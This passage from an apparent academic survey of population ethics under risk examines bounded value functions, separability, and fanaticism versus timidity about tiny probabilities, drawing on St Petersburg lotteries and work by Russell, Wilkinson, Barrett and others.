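Kosonen shows that every such rule conflicts with ex ante Pareto in some cases. Her general argument holds even if, as a defender might reply, people should be cautious with their own welfare too, so that the gamble may not be better for them. It compares leaving Ann as she is with a gamble that is equally likely to raise or lower her welfare by some amount δ. If the gamble is at least as good for her, then by ex ante Pareto, extended to ties, it must be at least as good overall, however much welfare other people have. So raising the total from δ to 2δ must add at least as much value as raising it from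 0 to δ, raising it from 2δ to 3δ must add at least as much again, and so on. The value of the total would then grow without limit. If leaving Ann as she is would be at least as good for her, the same reasoning applied to negative totals shows that the value would fall without limit. A function with limits on both sides must therefore violate ex ante Pareto at some level of other people's welfare, whatever attitude to risk is right for Ann.

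Kosonen uses a case of the following form to show that the conflict doesn't depend on Ann being neutral about risk. Suppose Ann's own utility has exactly the same curve as the social function, and she can have either 10 for sure or an even chance of 30. By her own utility, the gamble is better, by 0.115 to 0.091. Now suppose that strangers' total welfare will be 1,000 if her coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whatever we choose. She wins on heads, when the social function is already near its limit, so the bounded rule favours the sure option, by 0.50 to 0.46.

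A defender of bounded functions might point out that ex post prioritarianism also violates ex ante Pareto. But ex post prioritarianism gives the same verdict on a group's gamble however many unaffected strangers there are. The bounded rule overrules the ten people only if everyone else's total welfare is below 2,000. If the reason for overruling them were that a shared loss would be terrible, happy strangers in another galaxy shouldn't make it acceptable.

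Of the assumptions in Harsanyi's theorem, the bounded rule keeps expected utility for individuals and for society but gives up ex ante Pareto. Dropping the bound can conflict with standard expected utility theory, whose continuity axiom requires utilities to be bounded. There is no conflict for a fixed, finite group whose individual utilities are bounded, because their sum is also bounded. The conflict arises when there is no limit to how many people might exist. Kosonen notes that averaging avoids it, because an average of bounded utilities is bounded whatever the population size. But averaging brings back the dependence on strangers even for sure outcomes, and it overruled Bob in the earlier case where Ann's existence was uncertain.

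### The functions that ignore a known background

Not every curved function of the total responds to strangers. Write φ for the function, x for the total welfare of the people a choice affects and b for a background total that we know for certain. The background is irrelevant if the expected value of φ(x + b) always ranks prospects the same way as the expected value of φ(x). Two functions rank all prospects alike only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, so for every b there must be numbers α(b) and β(b) such that

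$$\varphi(x+b)=\alpha(b)\,\varphi(x)+\beta(b).$$

This is the equation that led to the power family, with addition in place of multiplication. If the function is smooth and has a positive slope, the same steps as before give

$$\varphi'(x+b)\,\varphi'(0)=\varphi'(x)\,\varphi'(b).$$

Adding two totals multiplies their slopes, apart from a constant. Only constant and exponential slopes do this, which leaves three possibilities, up to constants that don't affect the ranking:

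$$\varphi(x)=x,\qquad \varphi(x)=-e^{-kx},\qquad \varphi(x)=e^{kx},\qquad k>0.$$

*Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* proves this without assuming smoothness, and with any critical-level generalised utilitarian sum in place of total welfare.

The second possibility is bounded above. For example, the value of n good lives could be 1 − e^(−n/100). Saving 10 people for sure is then better than an even chance of saving 21, with an expected value of 0.0952 rather than 0.0947. Adding 1,000 unaffected lives to the background makes every difference in value about 22,000 times smaller. This is far more than the factor of 120 under n/(n + 100), but the ranking stays the same because all the differences shrink by the same factor.

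An uncertain background also cancels if it is statistically independent of the choice and its expected exponential value is finite. The expected value of a product of independent quantities is the product of their expected values, so the background again contributes a common factor. If the strangers' fate depends on the same coin as the gamble, the two are not independent, and the strangers can affect the ranking.

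Exponential functions still conflict with ex ante Pareto. For the ten people, this one ranks the sure option higher, at 0.63 to 0.44, and no known background could change that ranking. Replacing 100 in the exponent with 2,000 would make the ranking match the ten people's, but it would then contradict that of 200 people who faced the same choice together.

A more serious weakness is that the function has no lower limit, so the rule is fanatical about bad outcomes even though it avoids fanaticism about good ones. A total of −1,000 scores about −22,000, while no good outcome can score more than 1. So if a prospect has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to −1,000, no amount of good in the other 9,999 cases can make it better than a certain total of zero. For a total of −2,000, a chance of 1 in 400 million is enough to have this effect.

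This makes the exponential safe only where very bad totals are impossible. If the total can't fall below zero, its values stay between 0 and 1. Even then the rule can be extremely cautious, because it ignores a happy background as thoroughly as any other. A fall from 5,000 to 4,000 counts for about 22,000 times as much as the largest possible gain from 5,000, and the ratio is the same for a fall from 0 to −1,000 and the largest possible gain from 0. The third function, e^(kx), has the reverse problem, with a lower limit but no upper one, and it favours gambles. So no function with both an upper and a lower limit can ignore a known background.

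*Foundations* rules out both exponentials by adding the principle that, if everyone who exists would have the same welfare, a certainty of 10 billion people is exactly as good as an even chance of 5 or 15 billion. Average utilitarianism also satisfies this principle, so it isn't just a restatement of the total view. But anyone who wants to limit the value of large populations will reject it, since a limit makes the step from 10 to 15 billion worth less than the step from 5 to 10. *Foundations* mentions as a possible drawback of its additive rule that it isn't risk-averse about large changes in population size.

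### A limit for each person

We can also bound each person's contribution and add up the results:

$$V=\sum_i h(w_i),$$

where h is a bounded, increasing function. This rule is additive, so it is separable for sure outcomes, and its expected value ignores anyone who faces the same risks under both options. Whether it clashes with ex ante Pareto depends on what h measures. If a prospect is better for a person when it raises expected welfare, h makes the rule a form of ex post prioritarianism wherever it flattens out, and the familiar clash follows. But if h is the person's own utility function, so that very long or very happy lives really do have diminishing importance under risk for the people who live them, then the rule is Harsanyi's sum and there is no clash.

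That would deal with a one-in-a-million chance of an astronomically good life for Ann. But a one-in-a-million chance of saving 20 million people would still beat saving 10 people for sure if everyone's life would be equally good, because there is no limit on the number of bounded contributions. A known maximum population would limit the sum, though Kosonen points out that the maximum could be so high that tiny probabilities would still dominate our choices.

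A lower limit for each person is also hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that additional years of bad life become less and less bad. If those years don't become less bad, h should have no lower limit, even if it has an upper one.

### A limit for each region

Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, considers a model that divides the world into a near part and a far part, bounds the value of each and adds the two values. A choice that affects only nearby people then doesn't depend on what happens far away. If n lives in either part have a value of n/(n + 100), 1,000 distant lives add 0.909 to both options, and saving 10 people nearby is still better than the even chance of saving 21. The model also isn't fanatical, because the sum of two bounded values is bounded.

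Unlike a limit on the total, a limit on each region's value changes the ranking of sure outcomes. A thousand good lives in one galaxy have a value of 0.909, while 84 in each of two galaxies have a combined value of 0.913. So 168 people who are spread out count for more than a thousand equally happy people who live together, and moving people apart can make an outcome better without benefiting anyone. Russell points out that the model violates *Compensation*, which is roughly the principle that a big enough improvement in one region can always make up for a loss in the other. If 9,900 people live far away, their region already has a value of 0.99, and no improvement there can make up for the loss of two lives in a nearby population of ten.

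The original problem remains within each region, because the number of unaffected people there still affects whether a gamble with ten lives is worth taking. Someone therefore has to draw the boundaries, as with Grill's periods of birth. The limit on the sum also grows with the number of regions, so a separate limit of 1 for each of a billion galaxies lets the sum reach a billion.

Russell also describes a version that puts the inhabitants of each galaxy in some order and gives each successive person a smaller weight. If everyone's welfare lies between 0 and 1, the weighted sum is bounded however many people there are. It is also separable between individuals, because each person's weight depends only on their place in a fixed order and not on anyone's welfare. But it violates anonymity, since two equally happy people count for different amounts because of their places in the order, and it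 is hard to see what could justify that order.

### A limit on the difference an agent makes

The last option is to subtract the background before applying the bounded function. An agent would take the total welfare if it acted, subtract the total welfare if it did nothing, and apply n/(n + 100) to the difference. The welfare of people the agent can't affect cancels out, even if their fate is uncertain.

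In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) examine the more general attitude of aversion to risk in the difference one makes. They suspect it explains why many donors split their money between charities, or avoid projects that will probably achieve nothing but might do enormous good. A donor who was instead averse to risk in how well the world as a whole goes wouldn't have the same reasons to do these things.

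Their first objection is that this attitude violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose a coin toss will determine how good the world is. We can add 10 to the world's value however the coin lands, or add 21 only if it lands tails.

| Value of the outcome | Heads | Tails |
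|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Add 10 either way | 20 | 10 |
| Add 21 on tails | 10 | 21 |

Adding 10 either way results in an even chance of 10 or 20. Adding 21 on tails results in an even chance of 10 or 21, which is plainly better. But the bounded differences are the same as in the rescue case, so the agent prefers to add 10 either way, by 0.0909 to 0.0868. Subtracting the background removes the fact that the extra value would arrive just when the world would otherwise be at its worst, and even someone sympathetic to separability should want to keep that information about risk.

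Their second objection involves two agents, Rio and Renzo, whose gambles always have opposite outcomes. With the numbers used here, each can save 10 people for sure or take an even chance of saving 21. Two safe choices save 20 people, while two gambles are certain to save 21, because exactly one will succeed. Both agents know this and agree that saving 21 is better. Yet each will choose the safe option, whatever the other does, because it scores better on the difference he himself makes. Talking beforehand wouldn't change this, because even if they agreed to gamble, each would still face an even chance of having saved nobody.

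A bound on the total doesn't produce this conflict. Agents who share the same function and probabilities assign the same expected value to each combination of choices, so once they settle on the best one, none of them has reason to depart from it. Rio and Renzo could get the same result by counting the difference they make together, but Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should include only those two. Including everyone leads back towards caring about the world as a whole.

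Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences aren't purely benevolent, but leave open whether the desire to live a meaningful life could justify them. This desire may excuse a donor's choices, but it is a poor reason for a public policy.

*Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs. One is to ignore how the outcomes of different options line up across states of the world, for instance by sorting each option's outcomes from worst to best before taking differences. In the coin case, adding 10 either way would then make a difference of 10 and 10, while adding 21 on tails would make a difference of 10 and 11, so the better prospect is preferred. Sorting alone doesn't solve the problem for Rio and Renzo, though. If Renzo gambles, Rio's gamble still makes a sorted difference of 21 and 0, against 10 and 10 for the safe option. Another repair is to stop treating inaction as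 the only baseline. Most versions of this repair make the comparison between two options depend on whether a third is available, and they could support risky bets even more strongly than risk neutrality does.

### One large choice or many small ones

Whether an agent with a bounded function should gamble can also depend on whether it evaluates its choices separately or together. Suppose it faces the rescue choice a hundred times, with a separate coin toss each time. If it applies the function to each choice, it takes the safe option every time and saves 1,000 people. If it instead treats the hundred choices as a single policy, it gambles every time, because that scores about 0.912, while saving 1,000 people for sure scores 0.909. Gambling scores higher because it saves 1,050 people on average and the separate wins and losses mostly cancel out.

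Dividing up a choice can also lead an agent to take more risk. Suppose an organisation can produce 1,000 units of welfare for sure or take an even chance of 2,100. It should choose the sure option, because the expected value of the bounded function is 0.91 for that option and 0.48 for the gamble. Now suppose it splits the decision equally among 1,000 departments, which all rely on the same coin. Each department can produce 1 unit for sure or take an even chance of 2.1. The function is nearly linear at this scale, so the gamble has the higher expected value, 0.0103 compared with 0.0099. Every department therefore gambles, and together they take the same risk the organisation would have refused as a whole. Designers of AI systems with bounded goals would have to choose whether the limit covers one reply, one day's work or everything the system ever does, and each choice could lead to different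 behaviour.

An exponential function of the difference solves this problem for independent gambles, because its terms multiply and a hundred separate rescues get the same verdict as one. It fails for the thousand departments because their results all depend on one coin. A function of the world's total welfare handles both cases if the agent evaluates whole policies, since the final total is the same however we divide up the decisions. But the agent then has to estimate the background total, which subtracting the background was meant to avoid.

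## Tiny probabilities and the limits of separability

Bounded functions of total welfare avoid fanaticism, but they make whether a gamble is worth taking depend on the welfare of strangers. Beckstead and Thomas argue that every transitive way of avoiding fanaticism has the same problem. Russell restates their argument with a more general premise, separability for prospects, which says that adding the same background prospect to two options never changes which is better. This principle applies even when the background depends on the same chance event as the options. In that form it is too strong, and philosophers disagree about what should replace it.

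The puzzle begins with a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living another 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

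If the last ticket is better than the first, the ranking is fanatical. If some trade isn't worth making, however many years the devil adds, the ranking is *timid*, meaning that at some point no increase in a good can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The only other option is to deny transitivity and hold that every ticket is better than the one before but the last isn't better than the first.

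### Small steps to a long shot

Russell sets out the argument from separability in a table. In the version below, the entries are numbers of happy lives, and we can choose between two rescues nearby. We can't influence the distant galaxy, but the same chance event determines how many people live there.

| | Probability 0.99 | Probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Likely rescue | 9,000 | 0 |
| Unlikely rescue | 0 | 1,000 |
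| Distant galaxy | 1,000 | 0 |
| Likely rescue + distant galaxy | 10,000 | 0 |
| Unlikely rescue + distant galaxy | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A 99% chance of saving 9,000 lives is clearly better than a 1% chance of saving 1,000. By separability, the likely rescue must still be better when we include the distant galaxy. The last two rows then compare a 99% chance of 10,000 lives with 1,000 lives for sure. So separability supports the devil's kind of trade, in which we give up a little probability for a much larger good.

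We can repeat the step as often as we like, each time keeping 99% of the remaining probability and multiplying the number of lives by ten. The nearby comparison stays just as easy, because the likely rescue always saves nine times as many people and is 99 times as likely to succeed. After 2,000 steps we have a chance of about 1 in 540 million of saving 10^2003 lives. By transitivity, this is better than saving the 1,000 lives we started with. Enough steps would bring the probability below any given level, so the result is fanaticism.

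Anyone who rejects fanaticism but keeps transitivity must therefore reject one of these steps and deny, only because of what might exist in another galaxy, that the likely rescue is better. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the ratios can be far more extreme. A timid ranking must sometimes deny that it is better to create a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability.

A shorter proof by Russell needs no long series of steps. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, illustrates it with five equally likely states:

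| | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Long shot + background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Sure thing + background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The last two rows contain the same numbers, except that the long shot has 1,000 where the sure thing has 5. By stochastic dominance, the long shot is better with this background, and separability then makes it better without one. The same argument works for a one-in-a-million chance, given a million states and a large enough prize. In the five-state table, any prize above 5 would have been enough, and these are exactly the prizes that give the long shot a higher expected number of lives than the sure thing. The argument therefore supports choosing the long shot for its higher expected number of lives even when the gamble isn't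 extreme.

Timidity also looks bad in cases that involve no distant people. Suppose a raffle gives us a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We could change the prize so that 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999. A second change would raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998. Each change looks like an improvement, since it multiplies the number of lives saved in most wins by ten and adds only a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving one fewer. After a thousand such changes, we have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise save nobody. A view that prefers the original raffle to the final one must reject at least one of the changes.

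Fanaticism has serious problems of its own. Given very weak assumptions, it implies that any chance of an infinite good is better than every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If they were fanatical, they would probably spend nearly everything on research into producing it rather than on building a utopia, and continue until they were completely certain that it couldn't work.

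A little confidence in a fanatical theory may be enough to make someone fanatical. Suppose a person applies expected utility to their uncertainty about which theory of value is true, and prefers whatever all the theories favour. By Harsanyi's theorem, the person's utility function is then a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. If any of those functions is unbounded, so is the sum, unless the functions cancel out. Beckstead and Thomas accept that this could instead be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

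### A lottery that contradicts separability

If separability for prospects were true, the argument for fanaticism would be very strong. But separability for prospects can't be true if stochastic dominance holds and only the number of happy lives matters. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved the underlying result in 2009, and Zachary Goodsell applied it to population ethics.

The proof uses the *St Petersburg lottery*, W. We toss a fair coin until it lands heads, and if this takes n tosses, the lottery creates 2ⁿ happy lives. It has a one-half chance of creating 2 lives, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on. We also toss a bonus coin, which doesn't affect W. Lottery X creates one life if the bonus coin lands heads, and one fewer than twice the number W creates if it lands tails. Lottery Y is the same, but with heads and tails swapped for the bonus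 coin. The table's column headings give the bonus coin's result and the number of tosses of the main coin.

| | Heads, 1 | Heads, 2 | Heads, 3 | … | Tails, 1 | Tails, 2 | Tails, 3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 | … | 2 | 4 | 8 | … |
| X | 1 | 1 | 1 | … | 3 | 7 | 15 | … |
| Y | 3 | 7 | 15 | … | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
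| X + Y | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| W + W | 4 | 8 | 16 | … | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

X has a one-half chance of 1 life, a one-quarter chance of 3 and a one-eighth chance of 7. W has the same probabilities but gives one more life each time, so it is better than X by stochastic dominance. It is better than Y for the same reason. Suppose that one lottery takes place here and another in a distant galaxy. By separability, W + W is better than X + W, which is better than X + Y. But X + Y creates the same number of lives as W + W in every state, so W + W would have to be better than itself.

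Seidenfeld and his co-authors concluded that two prospects can differ in value even if they give the same probabilities to the same outcomes. If so, it matters morally which coins we toss in this case. Russell finds this untenable and also refuses to give up the idea that an option is better if it is certain to turn out better. That seems right, so either separability is false or the number of happy lives isn't all that matters.

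Goodsell (2020), in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, illustrates the dependence on strangers with the following case. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, on toss n, and then presses a red or a blue button at random. A representative of Saturn has already arranged for the blue button to create 2ⁿ people there. We must choose which button will create 2ⁿ people on Jupiter, all with good lives. If we choose red, exactly one of the planets will gain 2ⁿ people. If we choose blue, there is an equal chance that both planets will gain 2ⁿ people or that nobody will exist on either.

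| | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Blue | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

Red is therefore better by stochastic dominance, although no possible person has a better chance of existing under it. If Saturn's representative had chosen red, blue would have been better. News about Saturn therefore matters to a choice about Jupiter. Goodsell concludes from this that the Egyptology objection to averaging is not decisive.

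The case also refutes the unrestricted form of Personal Good, the principle that only each person's own chances matter. We used this principle earlier to derive separability from risk, but that derivation needed only a coin toss between two outcomes. It still works if we restrict the principle to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes.

Limiting only the number of people isn't enough to avoid the paradox. Suppose Ann and Bob both receive welfare 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ. Their total is 4 with probability one half, 8 with probability one quarter, and so on. Alternatively, a second coin could choose one of them to receive 2ⁿ⁺¹, while the other receives 2. Each person has the same chances as before, but the total is 6, 10, 18 and so on, which is better because it is 2 higher for every n. If there is a limit to how well one life can go, this version of the paradox disappears.

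Beckstead and Thomas anticipate the question of whether a paradox about infinite lotteries tells us anything about ordinary choices, and they object only to timidity's dramatic violations of separability. Russell replies that once we know separability has counterexamples, we should lose much of our confidence in judgements about particular cases too. An intermediate position is possible. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however closely the two parts are correlated. Ranking by expected lives therefore satisfies both separability and stochastic dominance as long as every expected value is finite, and the paradox needs lotteries whose expected value isn't. But fanatics can't easily dismiss such lotteries, because for any fanatical ranking we can choose prizes that grow fast enough to make a lottery better than every one of its own prizes.

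### Simple prospects and known backgrounds

Russell's first suggestion is to require separability only for *simple* prospects, which have finitely many possible outcomes. This version is consistent with stochastic dominance and strong enough to support both arguments for fanaticism above. But the restriction is hard to motivate. If strangers are irrelevant because we can't affect them, it shouldn't matter how many possible results their lottery has.

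Wilkinson adds in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* that the restricted principle lets our choices depend in practice on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg lottery, since we can't be completely certain that she didn't. Even if we knew that the total welfare of ancient Egypt was between 0 and 1,000, there would be infinitely many possible values in between, a case the restricted principle doesn't cover. This problem is less serious than Nefertiti's lottery, because a background with fixed limits has a finite expected value, and we could extend the principle to cover it.

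Another way to restrict separability is to ignore only backgrounds that we know for certain. This captures the original Egyptology objection and, unlike full separability, is consistent with stochastic dominance. It doesn't imply fanaticism by itself, and it lets uncertainty about distant people change our decisions.

Russell shows that separability comes close to implying fanaticism if we add the *sure-thing principle*. According to this principle, if two prospects are equally good unless some event happens, their overall ranking is the same as their ranking given the event. The proof also assumes that an even chance of a good or a bad outcome is always better than, worse than or as good as a neutral one, and that a large enough gain or loss in one region can always balance a change in another. It follows that the ranking is fanatical about goods, about bads or about both. The exponential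 functions in the previous section had the same defect, but this theorem doesn't assume that the ranking uses expected utility.

### Statistically independent backgrounds

Wilkinson's preferred repair requires us to ignore a background whenever it is statistically independent of the options, meaning that we could learn nothing about it from their results. This blocks the contradiction, because W, X and Y all depend on the same coin. It also blocks the argument with the distant galaxy, whose population depended on the same event as the rescues. But another argument for fanaticism uses independent backgrounds.

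Suppose we can save one life for sure or take a 10% chance of saving 20. Let B be the net number of good lives elsewhere, which is negative if bad lives outnumber good ones. For any target k, saving one life brings the total up to k only if B is exactly k − 1. The gamble brings it up to k if it succeeds and B has any of the 20 values from k − 20 to k − 1. So with this background, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure rescue to reach k if

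$$P(B=k-1)\ \le\ 0.1\times P(k-20\le B\le k-1).$$

If the 20 values are about equally likely, the right-hand side is about twice the left, because 20 × 0.1 = 2, the gamble's expected number of lives. The condition must hold for every k, however extreme, so the probabilities have to fall slowly in both directions. Suppose each step away from zero makes a value of B 5% less likely. The 20 values together are then always at least 12.8 times as likely as the single value k − 1, and the gamble stochastically dominates the sure rescue. By Wilkinson's principle, the gamble is then better whatever the background is.

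Whether the condition holds depends on the shape of the background's tails. With a bell curve, the probabilities fall faster and faster, so, far down the lower tail, the value k − 1 is much more likely than all the values below it together, and the condition fails. It also fails if B has a worst possible value. But a theorem by Christian Tarsney shows that if extreme values become unlikely slowly enough, the background will support any gamble with higher expected value.

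Stochastic dominance and Wilkinson's principle therefore together imply almost every verdict of expected total welfare, though they can leave ties undecided. For example, they require us to prefer an even chance of saving 21 people to saving 10 for sure. Anyone who thinks some risk aversion about total welfare is reasonable has to reject Wilkinson's principle.

Wilkinson finds no contradiction in combining the two principles, and there can't be one when outcomes are compared by their totals. We can count one prospect as at least as good as another if, when some independent background is added to both, the first is at least as likely to reach every total. It can't be that the first prospect is better with one background and the second is better with another, because adding both backgrounds at once would then make each prospect better than the other. The resulting ranking satisfies both principles,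 though it may leave some pairs of prospects unranked.

### Research in the Indus valley

Wilkinson (2020) had already used a background of this kind in *In defense of fanaticism*, where B is the value of events in the ancient Indus valley, about which archaeologists know even less than about Egypt. Suppose we don't consider a particular long shot better than a sure good, and no known background would change our judgment. If our uncertainty about the valley has the right shape, stochastic dominance makes the long shot better. Yet if years of research revealed B's value, we would conclude that the long shot isn't better, whatever that value was. We know this before doing the research, but until we have done it, we have to judge the long shot better.

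This argument relies on *reflection*, the principle that if one prospect wouldn't be better than another once we learned the answer to some question, whatever that answer was, it isn't better now. But reflection and stochastic dominance together rule out fanaticism. Take two independent St Petersburg lotteries, and add one life to every prize in the second. The second is then better by stochastic dominance. But once we learn its result, which is some finite number, a fanatic will prefer the first. This is true of every possible result, so reflection implies that the second lottery wasn't better. The premises of the Indology argument are therefore inconsistent.

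Reflection also conflicts with the view that some populations are incomparable. Suppose a coin toss will produce ten people at welfare 10 if it lands heads and 101 people at welfare 1 if it lands tails. Swapping the two outcomes would be exactly as good, so if we raise the ten people to 10.01 in the original arrangement, it becomes better than the swapped one. But if critical levels range from 0 to 5, the two possible populations are still incomparable, so the better arrangement isn't better given either result of the toss.

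Wilkinson responds by weakening the reasoning behind reflection. When a background is independent of our options, learning its value only shifts both options up or down by the same constant. Wilkinson thinks we can draw a conclusion in advance in this case, because the differences between the outcomes never change. The two St Petersburg lotteries aren't like this, so the contradiction doesn't arise.

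That is a reasonable motive for stopping at independence, but it won't persuade someone who ranks prospects by a bounded function of the total. They can accept Wilkinson's reasoning about research and still deny that adding a constant to every outcome's total leaves the ranking unchanged, since on their view a known background can make a gamble more or less attractive. Barrett also raises a practical difficulty. If we aren't sure about some fact of physics, human nature or religion that affects both distant people and the results of our choices, the background isn't independent, and Wilkinson's principle doesn't apply.

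### Keeping separability without fanaticism

Full separability is compatible with stochastic dominance if the value of each region has a limit, as in the near-and-far model described earlier. The W, X and Y argument then fails because we can't move lives freely between galaxies without changing the value of the outcome. Russell also proves that full separability rules out fanaticism, given stochastic dominance and two modest assumptions about how near and far outcomes compare, even though separability seemed to support fanaticism when we applied it only to simple prospects.

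Barrett defends moderation by discounting tiny probabilities instead of limiting value. Suppose a charity can save 1,000 lives for sure, while a research project has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. The project's expected value is a billion lives, but it will almost certainly achieve nothing. *Tail discounting* ignores outcomes so good that the chance of doing at least as well is below some threshold, so it favours the charity.

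This rule depends on the background too. If there is a 1% chance that 10²⁷ people will exist whatever we do, the chance of an outcome that good is above any plausible threshold, and the rule favours the project. Barrett therefore prefers to discount tiny probabilities of making an enormous difference, so that the strangers cancel out before we apply the threshold.

Barrett compares the devil's trades to removing grains from a heap of sand. Removing one grain never seems to stop it being a heap, but that doesn't show that a few grains are a heap. Similarly, the boundary between probabilities that matter and those we can neglect may be vague, which would explain why every trade looks good. The comparison helps answer the complaint that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but full separability is still violated wherever the boundary lies.

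Barrett answers that separability appeals to us only because we think we should ignore what we can't affect. That thought supports *baseline separability*, which lets us ignore what would happen whatever we chose, but doesn't let us add an arbitrary prospect to both options. Baseline separability still conflicts with stochastic dominance in Goodsell's planets example, because Saturn's lottery is part of the baseline. Barrett is inclined to keep baseline separability and apply dominance only to the differences we make. As with bounded differences, we must then sometimes choose a prospect that gives worse chances for the world as a whole.

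Discounting differences can also lead to a series of bad trades. Suppose someone ignores differences with probabilities up to 5%, an unrealistically high threshold that keeps the example short. If they are sure of $1,000,000, they will accept a 95% chance of it plus a certain $50 instead. From there, they will accept a 90% chance plus $100. Twenty such trades would leave them with $1,000. Barrett replies that fanatics face similar problems. A fanatic who has just learned the result of one St Petersburg lottery would pay to exchange it for another, whatever the result was. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen also counts such sequences of losing trades among the arguments against fanaticism.

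The debate is unresolved. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, examines arguments on both sides and argues for a middle position, that a range of attitudes to long shots can be rational but the most thoroughgoing forms of fanaticism and of its rejection cannot. Russell concludes that every consistent view is very strange and that it is too early to be confident in any of them. Barrett and Wilkinson each show that their own side can avoid outright contradiction, but neither gives the other side a decisive reason to change its view.

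The results are clearer for separability, which we can't require for all prospects while also accepting stochastic dominance and unlimited totals. "Unlimited totals" means that only total welfare matters and that it has no upper or lower limit. The table shows which combinations remain. Every row except the last assumes transitivity and stochastic dominance for final outcomes.

| Principles held together | Consistent? | Result |
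|---|---|---|
| Full separability and unlimited totals | No | W + W would be better than itself |
| Full separability and bounded value in each region | Yes | No fanaticism, but moving people between regions can change an outcome's value |
| Separability for simple prospects and unlimited totals | Yes | Fanaticism, and strangers' infinite lotteries can matter |
| Separability for independent backgrounds and unlimited totals | Yes | Almost every verdict of expected total welfare, including fanaticism |
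| Separability for known backgrounds, the sure-thing principle, comparable even chances and unlimited totals | Yes | Fanaticism about goods, bads or both |
| Separability for known backgrounds, reflection and unlimited totals | No | The Indology argument leads to fanaticism, which reflection rules out |
| Reflection and a bounded function of the total | Yes | No fanaticism, but even known strangers can matter |
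| Baseline separability and unlimited totals | No | Saturn's lottery changes the better choice for Jupiter |
| Baseline separability, with dominance only for the differences we make | Yes | Permits discounting of tiny probabilities, but can favour worse chances for the world |

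## How a large background population changes the verdicts

If enough people are unaffected by a choice, many rules that violate separability rank the options almost exactly as some separable rule would. In McMahan's example, for instance, averaging came to favour the group that added more total welfare once we counted another million people. Tarsney and Thomas prove limit theorems that explain this change and show that it also occurs under variable-value and egalitarian rules.

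### From averages to critical-level sums

Let Z be a background population with average welfare c, and let X be a group we could add to it. Write |X| and |Z| for the number of people in each and Tot(X) for the total welfare of X. Adding X changes the average by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tot}(X)+c|Z|}{|X|+|Z|}-c=\frac{\mathrm{Tot}(X)-c|X|}{|X|+|Z|}.$$

The numerator on the right is a critical-level sum, with c as the critical level. For another group, Y, the numerator is Tot(Y) − c|Y| and the denominator is |Y| + |Z|. If Z is much larger than both groups, the two denominators are almost equal, so the group with the larger critical-level sum raises the average more.

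In McMahan's example everyone in the background has welfare 1, so c = 1. The 100,000 people at 5 have a critical-level sum of 400,000, and the 1,000 people at 50 have a sum of 49,000. Averaging also ranks the larger group higher once the background has more than 12,820 people. Other comparisons need larger backgrounds, and no single size is enough for all of them.

The strangers still matter, because they determine c. If McMahan's background people had welfare 6 instead of 1, the sums would be −100,000 and 44,000, and the smaller group would be better however large the background was. So the Egyptology objection survives in a weaker form. Once there are enough ancient Egyptians, the verdict no longer depends on their exact number, but it still depends on their average welfare.

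Variable-value rules have the same limit. In a very large population, a few more people hardly change the multiplier, so only changes in the average make a difference. The population size at which this happens depends on the multiplier, which can be chosen to keep the rule close to the total view up to any size. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson find that, given plausible figures for everyone who ever lives and a very weak requirement about adding good lives, two leading variable-value rules must be nearly the same as total utilitarianism.

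### Egalitarian rules

Suppose a rule takes total welfare and subtracts a quarter of the average gap between two people, multiplied by the population's size. Raising Ann's welfare narrows her gap with everyone above her and widens it with everyone below. With a very large background population, the rule therefore gives a small gain for her a weight of 1.5 minus the share of the background that is worse off than she is. The weight is 1.5 if she is below everyone, 1 if she is at the median and 0.5 if she is above everyone.

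Since the background is fixed, this weight depends only on Ann's own welfare and falls as she becomes better off, so the rule has become prioritarian. But it still supports Temkin's judgement about the asteroid, because a benefit to the receiving planet counts for more when people on all the other planets are better off. As with averaging, the welfare of the unaffected people determines which separable rule applies.

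An egalitarian rule can also rank populations by the equally distributed equivalent defined earlier. As the background population grows, this ranking approaches that of a prioritarian sum whose critical level is the background's equally distributed equivalent. If half the background is at 0 and half at 100, and we calculate the equivalent using square roots, the critical level is 25, whereas averaging would set it at 50.

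How far a rank-weighted rule's weights fall determines which rule it approaches as the background population grows. If the weights level off above zero, it approaches total utilitarianism, provided that nobody we add is worse off than the worst-off person in the background. In Asheim and Zuber's geometric version, the weights fall towards zero, so priority for the worse off becomes absolute. The rule then approaches a version of leximin whose critical level is the highest welfare level in the background, as long as the background includes levels below, above and between those of the people affected.

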